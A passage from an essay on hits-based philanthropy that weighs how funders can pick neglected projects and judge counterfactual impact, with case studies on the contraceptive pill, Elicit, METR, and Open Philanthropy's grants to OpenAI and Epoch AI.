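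He also wants as few people as possible to make each decision, because a compromise among many people is unlikely to be an extraordinary bet. He thinks funders should give strong leaders money with few conditions attached. They should also know the other funders in a field and hesitate to pay for anything that would suit one of those funders.

In Karnofsky's ideal case, a trusted specialist is excited about a person whose unusual approach few others appreciate. The idea sounds strange to Karnofsky at first, but the specialist already knows the objections and has thought about them.

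Most of this description would also fit bad ideas, which sound strange, have few admirers and struggle to find other funders. Suppose that 15 of the 20 future hits among the 1,000 proposals sound strange, and so do 800 of the 980 failures. Three quarters of the hits then sound strange, but a strange proposal has only a 1.8% chance of being a hit, slightly below the 2% chance for a random proposal.

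Karnofsky warns that a funder who supports exciting projects that others have passed over may end up with those rejected for good reasons. He relies on the specialist's knowledge to guard against this, and how the specialist answers objections is better evidence of a likely hit than the project's strangeness. Still, people can become very good at defending projects they like, and a funder who lacks the specialist's knowledge may not notice.

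The research on startups gives his principles mixed support. Scott and colleagues found that much of the mentors' ability to predict success came from those with little or no experience in the venture's industry. They suggest that this ability came from combining many different opinions, which is hard to reconcile with leaving decisions to one specialist. But each venture had only a few specialists among its potential mentors, so the finding doesn't show that a specialist judges worse than anyone else.

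Karnofsky's willingness to take advice from friends looks riskier. *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) studied more than 18,500 scores that a venture capital firm's staff gave to over 7,000 applicants to its startup programme. Judges working alone scored a startup 8 to 11% higher if they shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or schooling, and these judges' scores predicted the startup's later performance less well than other judges' scores did. After group interviews and discussion, shared traits no longer had a detectable effect.

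On the other hand, some evidence supports Karnofsky's view that a good bet may appeal strongly to a few people and very little to others. *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success* (Gius 2024) examined 2,650 startups in 67 competitions with at least three judges each. Disagreement about the same startup accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. Among startups with the same average score, those with 20% more disagreement than usual later received a third more funding. They were also more likely to have annual revenues of over $1 million, and no more likely to close.

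The link between disagreement and revenue appeared only among the more distinctive half of the startups. Disagreement about a familiar idea may just mean that some judges were not paying attention. Gius's example of a useful disagreement is Airbnb. Paul Graham liked it, but the investor Fred Wilson turned it down because he could not imagine air mattresses replacing hotel rooms.

Split opinions are therefore a better sign than general rejection. A donor could ask five people to score each proposal separately, then look again at distinctive ones that received both very high and very low marks. Gius acknowledges that if every judge dislikes an idea, a donor cannot tell from the scores whether it is brilliant or bad.

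### The dilemma of recognition

If many people can recognise a future hit, one of them will probably fund it, but if hardly anyone can, the funder probably can't either. This is a bigger problem for the hits-based reply than ordinary forecasting errors are, because a funder might get better at picking hits and have less impact as a result.

Suppose other funders employ reviewers with similar tastes, so that the eight hits in the reviewer's best 100 have a replaceability of 0.98, while the 12 hits that the reviewer missed have a replaceability of 0.5. A funder who backs the best 100 spends $20 million and adds only $16 million. A funder who draws 100 proposals at random from the 900 rejects can expect 1.3 hits, which add about $67 million, more than three times the cost. This second funder also has roughly a one-in-four chance of getting no hits.

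If the replaceability of the recognisable hits is 0.9, the best 100 add $80 million, and the funder should prefer the reviewer's choices. On these figures, that holds unless their replaceability is above about 0.92. The strength of the dilemma therefore depends on how many other funders are looking at the same proposals.

AI safety now has plenty of funding for a hits-based portfolio. A $30 million portfolio would give a 95% chance of at least one hit. That is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to this area in 2025, and about 3% of the $1 billion it expected to exceed in 2026. A small donor who backs a safety project with a strong team and a clear plan is probably replacing money that a large funder would have given.

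A niche project with obvious commercial prospects can seek venture capital, a global market worth $337 billion in 2024 according to an estimate cited in *DIALECTIC* (2026). Tools that help people reason but earn little have fewer options, especially now that Coefficient Giving is winding down its fund for them. A donor with an ordinary ability to judge projects can have more impact by funding these tools, because fewer funders are competing to support them.

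AI may make the dilemma sharper. *DIALECTIC* describes an AI system that evaluates startups. In a test on past investment opportunities from five venture capital funds, the system was as precise as human investors in predicting success. That may be a modest standard, since Knicker and colleagues found that investors' portfolios resembled random picks. Such tests are also fair only if the underlying model has not learned the companies' outcomes from its training data. But if systems like this improve, any funder will be able to screen thousands of written proposals cheaply. A funder's advantage would then have to come from knowledge that isn't in the proposals, such as which editors would actually use a fact-checker.

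A funder can also escape the dilemma without special foresight if it wants something that companies don't, such as a free fact-checker for readers who won't pay. This works best when few other funders share that goal.

Sometimes people recognise good work but fail to support it. Gius (2025), in *Essays on Bayesian Entrepreneurship*, studied researchers who worked with unpopular AI methods. They tended to start companies only after doing well in a public evaluation, and those who did so later did better as entrepreneurs. For unpopular methods only, contest winners received disproportionately more resources than equally strong researchers who narrowly missed winning.

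The contest's runners-up are the kind of projects a hits-based funder should want. The results are public evidence of their quality, but other funders overlook them, perhaps because they want the reassurance of a prize before backing an unpopular method. A donor who wrote to the runners-up would need little skill at spotting talent, though the opportunity would shrink if many donors did the same.

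### Ways round picking

A funder can avoid some of the difficulty by paying for small trials before making the main grants. Suppose it chooses 100 of the 1,000 proposals at random, gives each $20,000 for a trial, and then gives another $180,000 to each of the ten that did best. The total cost is $3.8 million. The funder can expect two hits among the 100 proposals. If the ten include one of them, the cost per hit is $3.8 million, compared with $10 million for full grants to random proposals. The break-even replaceability rises from 0.9 to about 0.96.

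Sempere's finding that experienced grantees did better supports this approach. He describes a possible system in which people pursue an idea for free, show that they can do it, and are paid later. A small trial grant also lets people show what they can do, but doesn't exclude those who cannot afford to work unpaid. AI has also made software prototypes cheaper, so $20,000 buys a better trial than it once did.

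Trials have two drawbacks. A project that needs years to gain readers' trust may look like a failure after three months, which is how the funder in the example loses one of its two hits. A successful trial also attracts other funders, which makes the follow-on grant easier to replace. The first $20,000 may then have more counterfactual impact than the $180,000 that follows, so a funder with little money might do best to fund only trials and leave the larger grants to others.

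Fang and colleagues suggest using chance more openly, by having reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and the NIH then choose among these at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already using a lottery for one of its grant programmes. A lottery saves reviewers from making fine distinctions that they cannot make reliably. It also gives odd proposals in the best 20% the same chance as conventional ones, but it doesn't help ideas that are too odd to get that far.

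Another option is regranting, in which a funder gives several people their own budgets and lets each choose projects without having to persuade a committee. A regranter who has worked in newsrooms may know of a promising team that would never apply to a large foundation.

Fitzgerald and Ray offer indirect evidence on this. They compared 48 startups that the firm chose for their high average scores with 63 that it would have chosen instead if one judge's enthusiasm had been enough. The startups with broad support were less likely to go out of business and more likely to raise further money. But Fitzgerald and Ray also found some evidence that the startups with a single champion included more of the largest successes, which are what a hits-based funder wants.

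The comparison is not entirely fair, because the firm invested in the 48 and not in the 63. The money may have helped the first group survive, which makes the large successes in the second more impressive. The judges also gave these scores after interviewing the founders and discussing them as a group. Regranters should perhaps also talk to one another before each decides separately, because if they work in isolation, they may end up funding people like themselves.

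Finally, a funder can wait and pay only for results. It might promise $10 million to whoever produces a hit. An investor who backed 100 projects at $0.2 million each, with a 2% hit rate, would spend $20 million and expect two payments, just enough to break even. In practice, the funder would have to offer more, because investors want compensation for waiting and for the risk that the funder changes its mind.

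If a funder offers a prize for hits, investors have to pick the projects, and they have a strong reason to use whatever private knowledge they have. But the prize may also reward work that would have happened anyway. If a hit worth $100 million has a replaceability of 0.95, it adds only $5 million, so a $10 million prize is twice what the hit added. To set the right prize, the funder would have to work out how soon a rival would have done the same thing.

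## Whether a success made a difference

A fact-checker's counterfactual impact depends on the number of errors it catches and the number that newspapers would have caught if it had never existed. A very visible success may therefore have changed very little. A funder can count the first number but has to estimate the second from indirect evidence.

### Never, later or in another form

People who credit a project with a success may mean that without the project, the success would never have happened, would have come later, or would have taken another form.

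"Never" is the hardest of these claims to support, because it covers everyone who might have tried at any time. There is some support for it if people could have made the thing long before anyone did. An essay in Asterisk about a timeline of more than 1,550 technologies gives the hourglass as an example. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Even such a long delay only suggests that the wait for another inventor might have been long.

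The best evidence on whether a success would otherwise have come later is who else was working on the problem, how far they had got, and what they still lacked. A rival team with a working fact-checker and two interested editors is probably months behind, while a team with only a proposal may be years behind or may never finish.

Refusals by other funders also help to show how long the delay would have been, but their reasons matter. If five foundations turned a project down because they doubted it could work, a second team with the same idea would probably have struggled to raise money too. If they turned it down because they were already funding a rival, the refusals suggest the delay would have been short.

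Showing that a project changed the form a tool took requires comparing versions that people developed separately. If two teams independently build fact-checkers that show a source beside each claim, neither can take much credit for that feature. If only one team does so and others copy it later, that team may have changed what fact-checkers are like. This kind of evidence matters most to donors who want to steer AI.

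A rival product released a month after a hit must already have been under way, but one released two years later may exist only because the hit showed that the idea worked. The date a rival project started is therefore more useful than its release date for judging whether the hit made a difference. The absence of later rivals proves little, since people often stop working on a problem once somebody has solved it. Carl Djerassi, a chemist who helped to create the contraceptive pill, gives the structure of DNA as an example in *The right Pill at precisely the right time* (2001). He thinks somebody else would probably have found it within months of James Watson and Francis Crick if the two had not already announced it.

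### Hindsight and the missing rivals

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. It can make a success look inevitable, and therefore replaceable, even when several funders had judged it hopeless. Founders' memoirs often mislead in the opposite direction by exaggerating how much each decision mattered to the project's survival. Documents written before the outcome are a better guide. A rejection letter shows what a funder thought at the time, and a rival's internal plan shows what the rival intended to do.

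Survivorship bias affects the search for rivals as well as the choice of successes. The timeline in Asterisk normally includes only the first of several independent inventions, except in cases such as writing, where the separate versions had different consequences. This keeps the diagram readable but leaves out the people who might have replaced each inventor.

A funder's own case studies need similar care. Suppose a funder has 20 successes and writes about the one that seems to have depended most on its money. Because of the optimiser's curse, the funder will tend to have overestimated that dependence. The grantee is rarely neutral either, since thanking a funder takes little effort and may help with the next application.

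### Sharing the credit

Most successes have several contributors, which complicates the arithmetic. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that counterfactual impact can then be a misleading measure.

Suppose two funders support the same project, and its result is worth 100. If either grant would have been enough, removing one funder changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0. If the project needed both grants, removing either funder loses the whole result, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100. The two impacts add up to 0 in the first case and 200 in the second, although the result is worth 100 in both.

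Sempere prefers Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. If contributors join one at a time, each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds, and their Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining. When either grant is enough, the first funder to join adds 100 and the second adds nothing. When the project needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each funder comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 50 in both cases.

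| | Either grant is enough | The project needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact of each funder | 0 | 100 |
| Total of the two impacts | 0 | 200 |
| Shapley value of each funder | 50 | 50 |
| Total of the two Shapley values | 100 | 100 |

EA Forum's *Shapley values* lists some attractive properties of the method: the shares always add up to the total, people who contribute the same amount get the same credit, and the order in which they actually joined makes no difference. These make it useful for dividing a prize, or for adding up many funders' achievements without counting the same hit twice. If every funder of a shared success claims all of it, hits-based funding will look more productive than it is.

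But the table also shows why Shapley values can mislead someone choosing a grant, since they are the same whether a funder is redundant or indispensable. Suppose a donor can support a fact-checker worth 300, which another foundation is 99% likely to fund anyway, or a smaller one worth 100 that nobody else will fund. If either funder could pay for the larger project alone, a simple Shapley calculation gives the donor 150 for it and 100 for the smaller one. The smaller one is the better grant, because the donor's expected counterfactual impact is 100 there and only 3 for the larger project.

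A donor can make the opposite mistake when a partner has already paid. If a project worth 150 needs two grants and the partner's money is already spent, the donor's Shapley value is 75. A separate project worth 100 then looks better, but choosing it would give up 150 to gain 100. The donor should take the partner's payment as given and ask what its own grant would add.

Counterfactual reasoning can also go wrong when two funders decide at the same time. Suppose a result worth $100 needs $60 from each of them. Each funder reasons that $60 buys a result worth $100, so together they spend $120 on it. The Shapley value of each grant is only $50, which is less than the $60 it costs. If either grant would be enough, each funder may expect the other to pay, so neither does. Both mistakes come from treating a joint decision as two separate ones, and the funders can avoid them by talking to each other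 first.

A funder choosing a grant therefore needs to estimate the grant's expected counterfactual impact, given what the others have done or are likely to do. The donor's replaceability of 0.8 in the earlier example was an estimate of this kind, and it allowed for other funders as well as other teams. Shapley values are more useful once the result is known and people want to divide the credit.

### Comparing winners with near-misses

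Economists can sometimes measure the counterfactual impact of funding without working out what would have happened to each recipient otherwise. The US Department of Energy holds competitions for research grants in which it ranks the small firms that apply. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms just above the cut-off for a grant with firms just below it. These firms should be much alike apart from the money, so if their later results differ sharply at the cut-off, the grant is the likely cause.

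Sabrina Howell had rankings of grant applicants from 1995 to 2013. An early-stage grant, worth $150,000 in the later years, roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital and led to more patents and revenue. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), gives the increase as from 10% to 19%. Of every 100 winners, then, 19 raised venture capital, and about 10 of those would have done so without the grant. By this measure, the grant's average replaceability among successful winners is about 0.53.

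The effects were larger for firms that were short of money. Howell also doubts that investors were simply treating the award as a sign of quality. Santoleri and colleagues used the same method on a broader range of places and industries. They could test the quality explanation directly because some firms received a quality stamp without funding, and those firms did no better afterwards.

Howell's results for second grants support the earlier suggestion that a small trial grant may have more counterfactual impact than the larger grant that follows. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of the research, Howell reports that the larger second grants had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in citation-weighted patents. Almost 40% of first-round winners did not apply for a second grant, and Howell found that those that did tended to be the weaker firms.

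This method works well for averages because luck tends to cancel out over many firms, but that doesn't help in judging a single hit. The comparison doesn't show which ten of the 19 firms that raised money would have succeeded without the grant. A firm near the top of the ranking may also differ from those near the cut-off, perhaps because other funders were competing to support it.

Rare hits are hard to study even as a group. If a grant doubled a project's chance of becoming a hit from 1% to 2%, a comparison of 100 winners with 100 near-misses would still find at least as many hits among the near-misses about 39% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need more than 2,000 projects in each group. Few funders of niche AI projects will ever make that many grants.

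Comparing firms can also overstate what society gained. Suppose one team wins a grant and sells its fact-checker to 50 newspapers, while a team that narrowly missed the grant closes. The two teams' results differ greatly, but if the second team would otherwise have sold an equally good tool to the same newspapers, readers have gained nothing. A funder could learn something about its average impact by scoring all its applicants and tracking the rejected ones, but to judge its biggest success, it would still need to investigate what that project's rivals were doing.

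### Katharine McCormick and the pill

Karnofsky counts the contraceptive pill, whose development Katharine McCormick funded, among philanthropy's hits. How much difference her funding made depends on whether others were developing the necessary hormones and whether they would have tested them as contraceptives.

The hormones would have existed without her. In October 1951 Djerassi's team at Syntex, a small company in Mexico City, made norethindrone, a synthetic relative of the hormone progesterone that works when taken by mouth. Frank Colton, a chemist at the American company G. D. Searle, made norethynodrel, which differs from norethindrone only in the position of one double bond. According to *Progestin*, neither chemist intended his compound for birth control.

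It is less clear whether the two discoveries were independent. *Progestin* dates Colton's compound to 1953, and Djerassi recalls in a Web of Stories interview, *Synthesising orally active progesterone*, that Syntex published its first report in March 1952. If those dates are right, Colton could have read about norethindrone before making his own version. *A detailed review of pharmacokinetics/pharmacodynamics of progestogens in oral contraception* puts both compounds in 1951, which would make independence more likely. Djerassi writes that his group "just happened to be first", and thinks the question doesn't really matter because, given the state of steroid chemistry, somebody could have made the compounds at about that time.

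The trials were much harder to replace. McCormick paid for the work of the biologist Gregory Pincus after Searle had refused to fund him. According to PBS's *G.D. Searle Develops the Pill*, the company refused because thirty states still had laws against birth control, it feared a Catholic boycott, and its executives could not imagine healthy women taking a pill every day. Searle did supply samples of its compound.

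PBS's *Katharine Dexter McCormick (1875-1967)* adds that the government and medical institutions wanted nothing to do with such research either. *Women's Trials* (Junod and Marks, 2002) reports that Britain's Medical Research Council refused in 1956 even to sponsor monitoring of the new drug. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, McCormick eventually gave more than $2 million (about $20 million in today's money). She rejected advice to spread it across many laboratories because she wanted a product, not general research.

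It is not certain how much the project needed her at the start. PBS dates her first cheque, for $40,000, to June 1953. American Heritage's *The Story Of The Pill* (2024) places it in early 1951, shortly before Pincus's colleague Min-Chueh Chang began testing progesterone on rabbits that April. If PBS is right, the laboratory work began two years before her money arrived. Either way, she was paying by 1956, when the large and expensive field trials started in Puerto Rico.

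In 1956 a biologist at the British company ICI surveyed the prospects for oral contraception, and the company then began its own project. *Tamoxifen from Failed Contraceptive Pill to Best-Selling Breast Cancer Medicine* (Quirke, 2017) describes how the compound ICI made in 1962 stimulated ovulation in women instead of suppressing it, and later became an important cancer drug. ICI was therefore a rival to Pincus but could not have replaced him on time. Its survey also suggests that a later contraceptive might have taken another form, since it called for a medicine that people would take only occasionally and considered hormones for men.

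Searle itself was the most likely substitute. In June 1957 American regulators approved Enovid, its version of the drug, for menstrual disorders and infertility. Many women used it as a contraceptive, and the most common estimate is that more than 500,000 were taking it by 1959. Searle saw how large the market could be and began pressing the researchers to hurry. Both companies would probably have sold their hormones for menstrual disorders even if McCormick had never met Pincus, and doctors would eventually have noticed that they prevented pregnancy. By September 1960 Edward Tyler's group in Los Angeles had given norethindrone to 570 patients, partly funded by the Population Council, so by then another philanthropic funder was willing to pay for contraceptive research.

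Regulators approved Enovid as a contraceptive in June 1960, and Syntex's compound reached the market as a rival pill in 1962. That gap of about two years probably understates McCormick's lead. In Web of Stories' *International contribution in the development of the pill*, Djerassi explains that Syntex's first American partner, Parke-Davis, gave up the contraceptive licence because it feared a boycott, and came back after no boycott happened. Searle had taken that risk first with Enovid, and without it, rivals would not have had that reassurance.

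A longer delay could have prevented the pill from being developed at all. Djerassi argues that if chemists had made norethindrone 15 years later, there would probably be no pill today. By then the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, regulators had become much stricter, and lawsuits had made companies wary of giving new drugs to healthy people. Djerassi has an interest in stressing the date of his own discovery, and his argument is about a delay in the chemistry, not in the trials. But trials that began in 1962 instead of 1956 would have met some of the same obstacles.

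The pill also shows how the measures of credit differ when some contributors are interchangeable. Suppose the pill was worth 60 units and needed McCormick's money and a hormone from either Searle or Syntex. McCormick's counterfactual impact is 60, and each company's is 0, because the other could have supplied the hormone. Averaging over the six possible orders gives Shapley values of 40 for McCormick and 10 for each company. This simple version ignores all other contributors, including Pincus and the women in the trials, but it fits the evidence that money for testing was scarcer than hormones.

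McCormick very probably made a difference, mainly by bringing the pill forward. It seems about 80% likely that without her it would have come at least three years later, and perhaps 15% likely that it would have taken decades or never arrived. Her funding was a hit even if it only brought the pill forward by a few years. If the pill came five years sooner and an average of a million women used it during that time, her gifts bought five million years of use at about $4 per year of use in today's money.

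### Ought and Elicit

Ought was a nonprofit that wanted AI to help people reason. It built Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers and extracts information from them. Elicit divides a question into steps that a person can check. About 10,000 people used it in August 2022, and Elicit reported over 200,000 monthly users a year later. By then Elicit had become a separate company. Ought (2023) announced that the company had raised $9 million, that most of the staff had moved there, and that Ought expected to operate minimally for the next few years.

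Large labs later released tools that do similar work. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2 February 2025) announced an agent that searches many online sources and writes a report in tens of minutes. Elicit already had 10,000 monthly users about 30 months earlier. That is the longest lead over OpenAI that one could reasonably claim. Smaller companies such as Undermind also built research assistants, so Elicit's lead over its nearest substitute was probably shorter.

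Elicit's dependence on the large labs further shortens the lead it could plausibly have had. According to Times Higher Education, it uses versions of ChatGPT and Claude for different parts of its work. Once such models were available, other teams could build on them too. Barnett and colleagues would predict this pattern, in which several teams build the same thing soon after its prerequisites exist.

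Elicit's quality is only indirect evidence of its impact. Elicit reported in May 2026 that its search had found 95% of the relevant papers in tests on 994 systematic reviews from Cochrane, a medical research network. That figure says little about counterfactual impact unless one knows how many papers researchers would have found by other means. A comparison with rivals is more useful. In a comparison run by Elicit, evaluators rated the main answers in its reports 4.3 for accuracy, against 4.0 for both ChatGPT's deep research and Undermind. The differences between the tools' main answers were small and generally not statistically significant.

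Elicit did better in other comparisons. The same evaluators said it saved them a meaningful amount of time, and in July 2026 Elicit reported beating five other search systems at finding the papers that biomedical experts rely on. The company ran all these tests itself, so the results may be biased in its favor. Still, they suggest it has kept some advantage in careful literature searches even after the large labs entered the market.

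A temporary lead can be valuable. Users told Ought that Elicit saved them one or two hours a week. If 20,000 researchers each saved one hour a week that no other tool would have saved them, a one-year lead would save about a million hours, and a six-month lead about half that. Ought's stated aim of keeping AI's ability to help people reason "as advanced as technologically feasible at any moment in time" was mainly about timing, and Elicit probably achieved some of it.

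Ought also hoped to change the form of AI. It wanted Elicit to show that systems built from steps people can check could compete with systems trained end to end, so that others would adopt the approach out of self-interest. OpenAI instead presented deep research as an agent that works independently. OpenAI may have borrowed ideas from Elicit, but the resemblance between the products is weak evidence of that, since any tool that automates research has to search for documents and summarise them. If a lab adopted Ought's distinctive method and gave Elicit as its reason, that would be good evidence that Ought had steered AI development.

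The donors' own impact may have depended on when they gave. In 2019 Ought got almost all its money from two sources, so losing one might have hurt it badly. But the Long-Term Future Fund, which made a small grant, thought Ought was limited more by hiring than by money. An extra dollar may have had little effect at that stage, even though the first few grants could have been essential. By 2023 private investors were willing to fund it, which made further donations easier to replace.

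Elicit probably (about 70%) gave researchers a useful tool at least six months before they would otherwise have had an equivalent. The chance that it has substantially changed how the large labs build AI is perhaps 10%. On these estimates, Ought was a success that made a modest difference, though its remaining stake in Elicit could fund more work if the company does well.

### METR

METR is a small nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. By November 2026 it had gained access that few outsiders have. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

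Other evaluators could have done some of this work. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested leading models since soon after it opened in November 2023, and has far more money than a typical nonprofit. Apollo Research, another small organisation, looks for signs that models deceive their users. The labs also have their own testing teams. If METR had never existed, some of its staff would probably have joined one of these groups.

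The team that became METR started early, testing a version of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, several months before the British institute opened. An early start matters more here than it did for Elicit, because companies are reluctant to show confidential data to strangers. A rival could copy a published test in weeks but would need years to build a similar record of handling secrets well. But Anthropic decides who gets access. If it wanted an outside assessment, it could have invited another group, whose report might have been nearly as good.

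METR is probably hardest to replace in the form its assessment took, which was a public contradiction of the company that had given it access. A company's own staff might have reached the same estimate without publishing it, and a government institute might have given it only to ministers. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

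It is harder to tell whether the assessment changed anything. METR published it on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR may have influenced this decision, but Anthropic attributed the decision to its expectations about future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed from current models. Drafts from before the assessment would show whether Anthropic had already reached that view. Without them, the timing is not enough to credit METR with the announcement.

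Without METR, somebody else would almost certainly have been testing leading models. But there is about a 65% chance that METR made a public outside assessment as detailed as this one available at least a year earlier. Larger effects are doubtful. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that METR has so far changed a major decision about which AI systems a leading company builds or releases. A single case of a company cancelling or delaying a release because of METR's findings would raise that estimate considerably.

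## When a hit does harm

A project can make an enormous difference and still leave the world worse off. In an interview published as *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said that philanthropy had changed the world "for the better and for the worse". *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an example of a small action that did great harm. Australia had almost no wild rabbits until 1859, when a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two. He thought they could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

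The mechanisms that can make a small project pivotal work the same way whether its effect is good or bad. If newspapers copy one another, a fact-checker that wrongly flags true claims would spread just as far as an accurate one, at least until somebody noticed the errors. Likewise, adding an extra red ball to the urn early on helps red even if blue is the better technology.

### The arithmetic of harm

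In the earlier example, each project had a 2% chance of becoming a $100 million hit, and the replaceability of hits, r, was 0.5. Each project's expected value was therefore $1 million, before its $0.2 million cost. Suppose each project also has a 1% chance of becoming a harmful hit of the same size, again with r at 0.5. The expected harm is 0.01 × $100 million × 0.5 = $0.5 million, which leaves a net value of $0.3 million after the cost. If nobody else would have caused the harm, r for the harmful hit is 0, the expected harm doubles to $1 million, and the net value falls to −$0.2 million.

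| Replaceability of good hits | Replaceability of harmful hits | Net value per project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | $0.7 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.3 million |
| 0.5 | 0 | −$0.2 million |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −$0.1 million |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −$0.5 million |

When a funder looks for neglected projects, both the good and the harm those projects do are less likely to have happened without the funding. If no company would have built a certain tool, for example, its flaws would not exist without the grant.

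A reviewer who is good at spotting large effects also needs to be able to tell good hits from harmful ones. Suppose a skilled reviewer finds projects that are four times as likely to become hits of either kind, so that 8% do good and 4% do harm. With r at 0.5 for both, the net value per project rises from $0.3 million to $1.8 million. But if the harm is irreplaceable, the extra good and harm cancel out, and the funder still loses $0.2 million per project.

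Harm may also be rarer and more severe than this. A 0.1% chance of doing $1 billion of harm has the same expected cost as a 1% chance of doing $100 million. But a funder who makes 149 such grants has an 86% chance of never seeing a harmful hit. It could easily conclude that each project adds $0.8 million, when the true figure is $0.3 million.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant to OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether a hit has done good or harm. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership in which it would give $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

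Open Philanthropy's reasoning was openly hits-based, in that it was willing to spend a lot "for a relatively small chance of very large impact". It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This was an excellent forecast of OpenAI's importance, but whether the grant did any good depends on what the money bought.

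Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the work the grant would fund. OpenAI had other large sources of funding, so the $30 million was probably quite replaceable. The board seat was less replaceable, because few other funders would have used it to press for safety research and analysis of future policy problems.

OpenAI may also have gained an endorsement. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted Open Philanthropy's support for its claim to be a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. If the endorsement helped OpenAI recruit people who cared about safety, it could have made the company more careful or just more capable.

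The grant's defenders emphasise the board seat. One commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, credits Karnofsky with making room for safety and governance concerns and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter adds that any board member's counterfactual influence is hard to establish, and rejects the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without Open Philanthropy.

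That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the grant for everything OpenAI has done, but it describes Karnofsky's efforts more than their results. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", and encouraging leaders to think about safety does not meet that standard.

Later events also suggest that a board seat carried less power than it seemed to. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. If a majority of the board could not enforce that decision, one member could hardly have forced OpenAI to slow down.

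Critics of the grant tend to believe that OpenAI has made AI more dangerous by speeding it up and intensifying competition. They can accept that OpenAI would have existed anyway and still object to the grant, because without it OpenAI might have had a little less money or credibility. Suppose OpenAI does $100 billion of harm, and 0.1% of that would not have happened without the grant. The grant then did $100 million of harm, more than three times its cost, even though the harm had a replaceability of 0.999. But if the board seat prevented 0.2% of the harm, the grant did more good than harm.

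Personal ties make Open Philanthropy's judgement harder to trust. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its announcement that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may have helped Open Philanthropy understand OpenAI better, but the study of venture capital judges found that shared backgrounds raised scores and made them less accurate. Five months later, according to a footnote in Karnofsky's essay on hits, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with. Outsiders have therefore had less information for judging its later grants.

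It seems about 90% likely that OpenAI would have grown much as it did without the grant. There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that Karnofsky's presence changed an important decision about safety or governance. Because OpenAI's effects may be so large, these estimates are not enough to tell whether the grant did more good than harm. A funder can therefore find an enormously important organisation early and still not know, nearly ten years later, whether helping it was a mistake.

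### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, Open Philanthropy supported this research to help people understand the pace of progress and forecast its economic effects. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from Open Philanthropy between June 2022 and March 2025, totaling about $13.3 million. That is about 90% of the donations listed for that period, though the list leaves out gifts below $70,000.

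On 17 April 2025, three people from Epoch AI launched Mechanize. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Matthew Barnett had already left Epoch AI, while Tamay Besiroglu, one of its founders, and Ege Erdil planned to stay for about another month. The head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor. Others asked whether Epoch AI's research had been helping companies build more powerful models all along.

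*Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) names the company's backers, including the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. Open Philanthropy is not among them. Its grants went to Epoch AI, so the accusation that it funded Mechanize is wrong on this evidence. A more defensible claim is that it paid for much of Epoch AI, where Mechanize's founders had worked together.

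Several things would have to be true for that to matter. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Epoch AI would not have existed without Open Philanthropy, and a 50% chance that Mechanize's founders would never have started such a company without Epoch AI, and that rivals would have done 90% of what Mechanize did. Open Philanthropy is then responsible for 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 4% of Mechanize's effect. If Mechanize does $100 million of harm, Open Philanthropy's share is $4 million, which the value of Epoch AI's research could easily outweigh.

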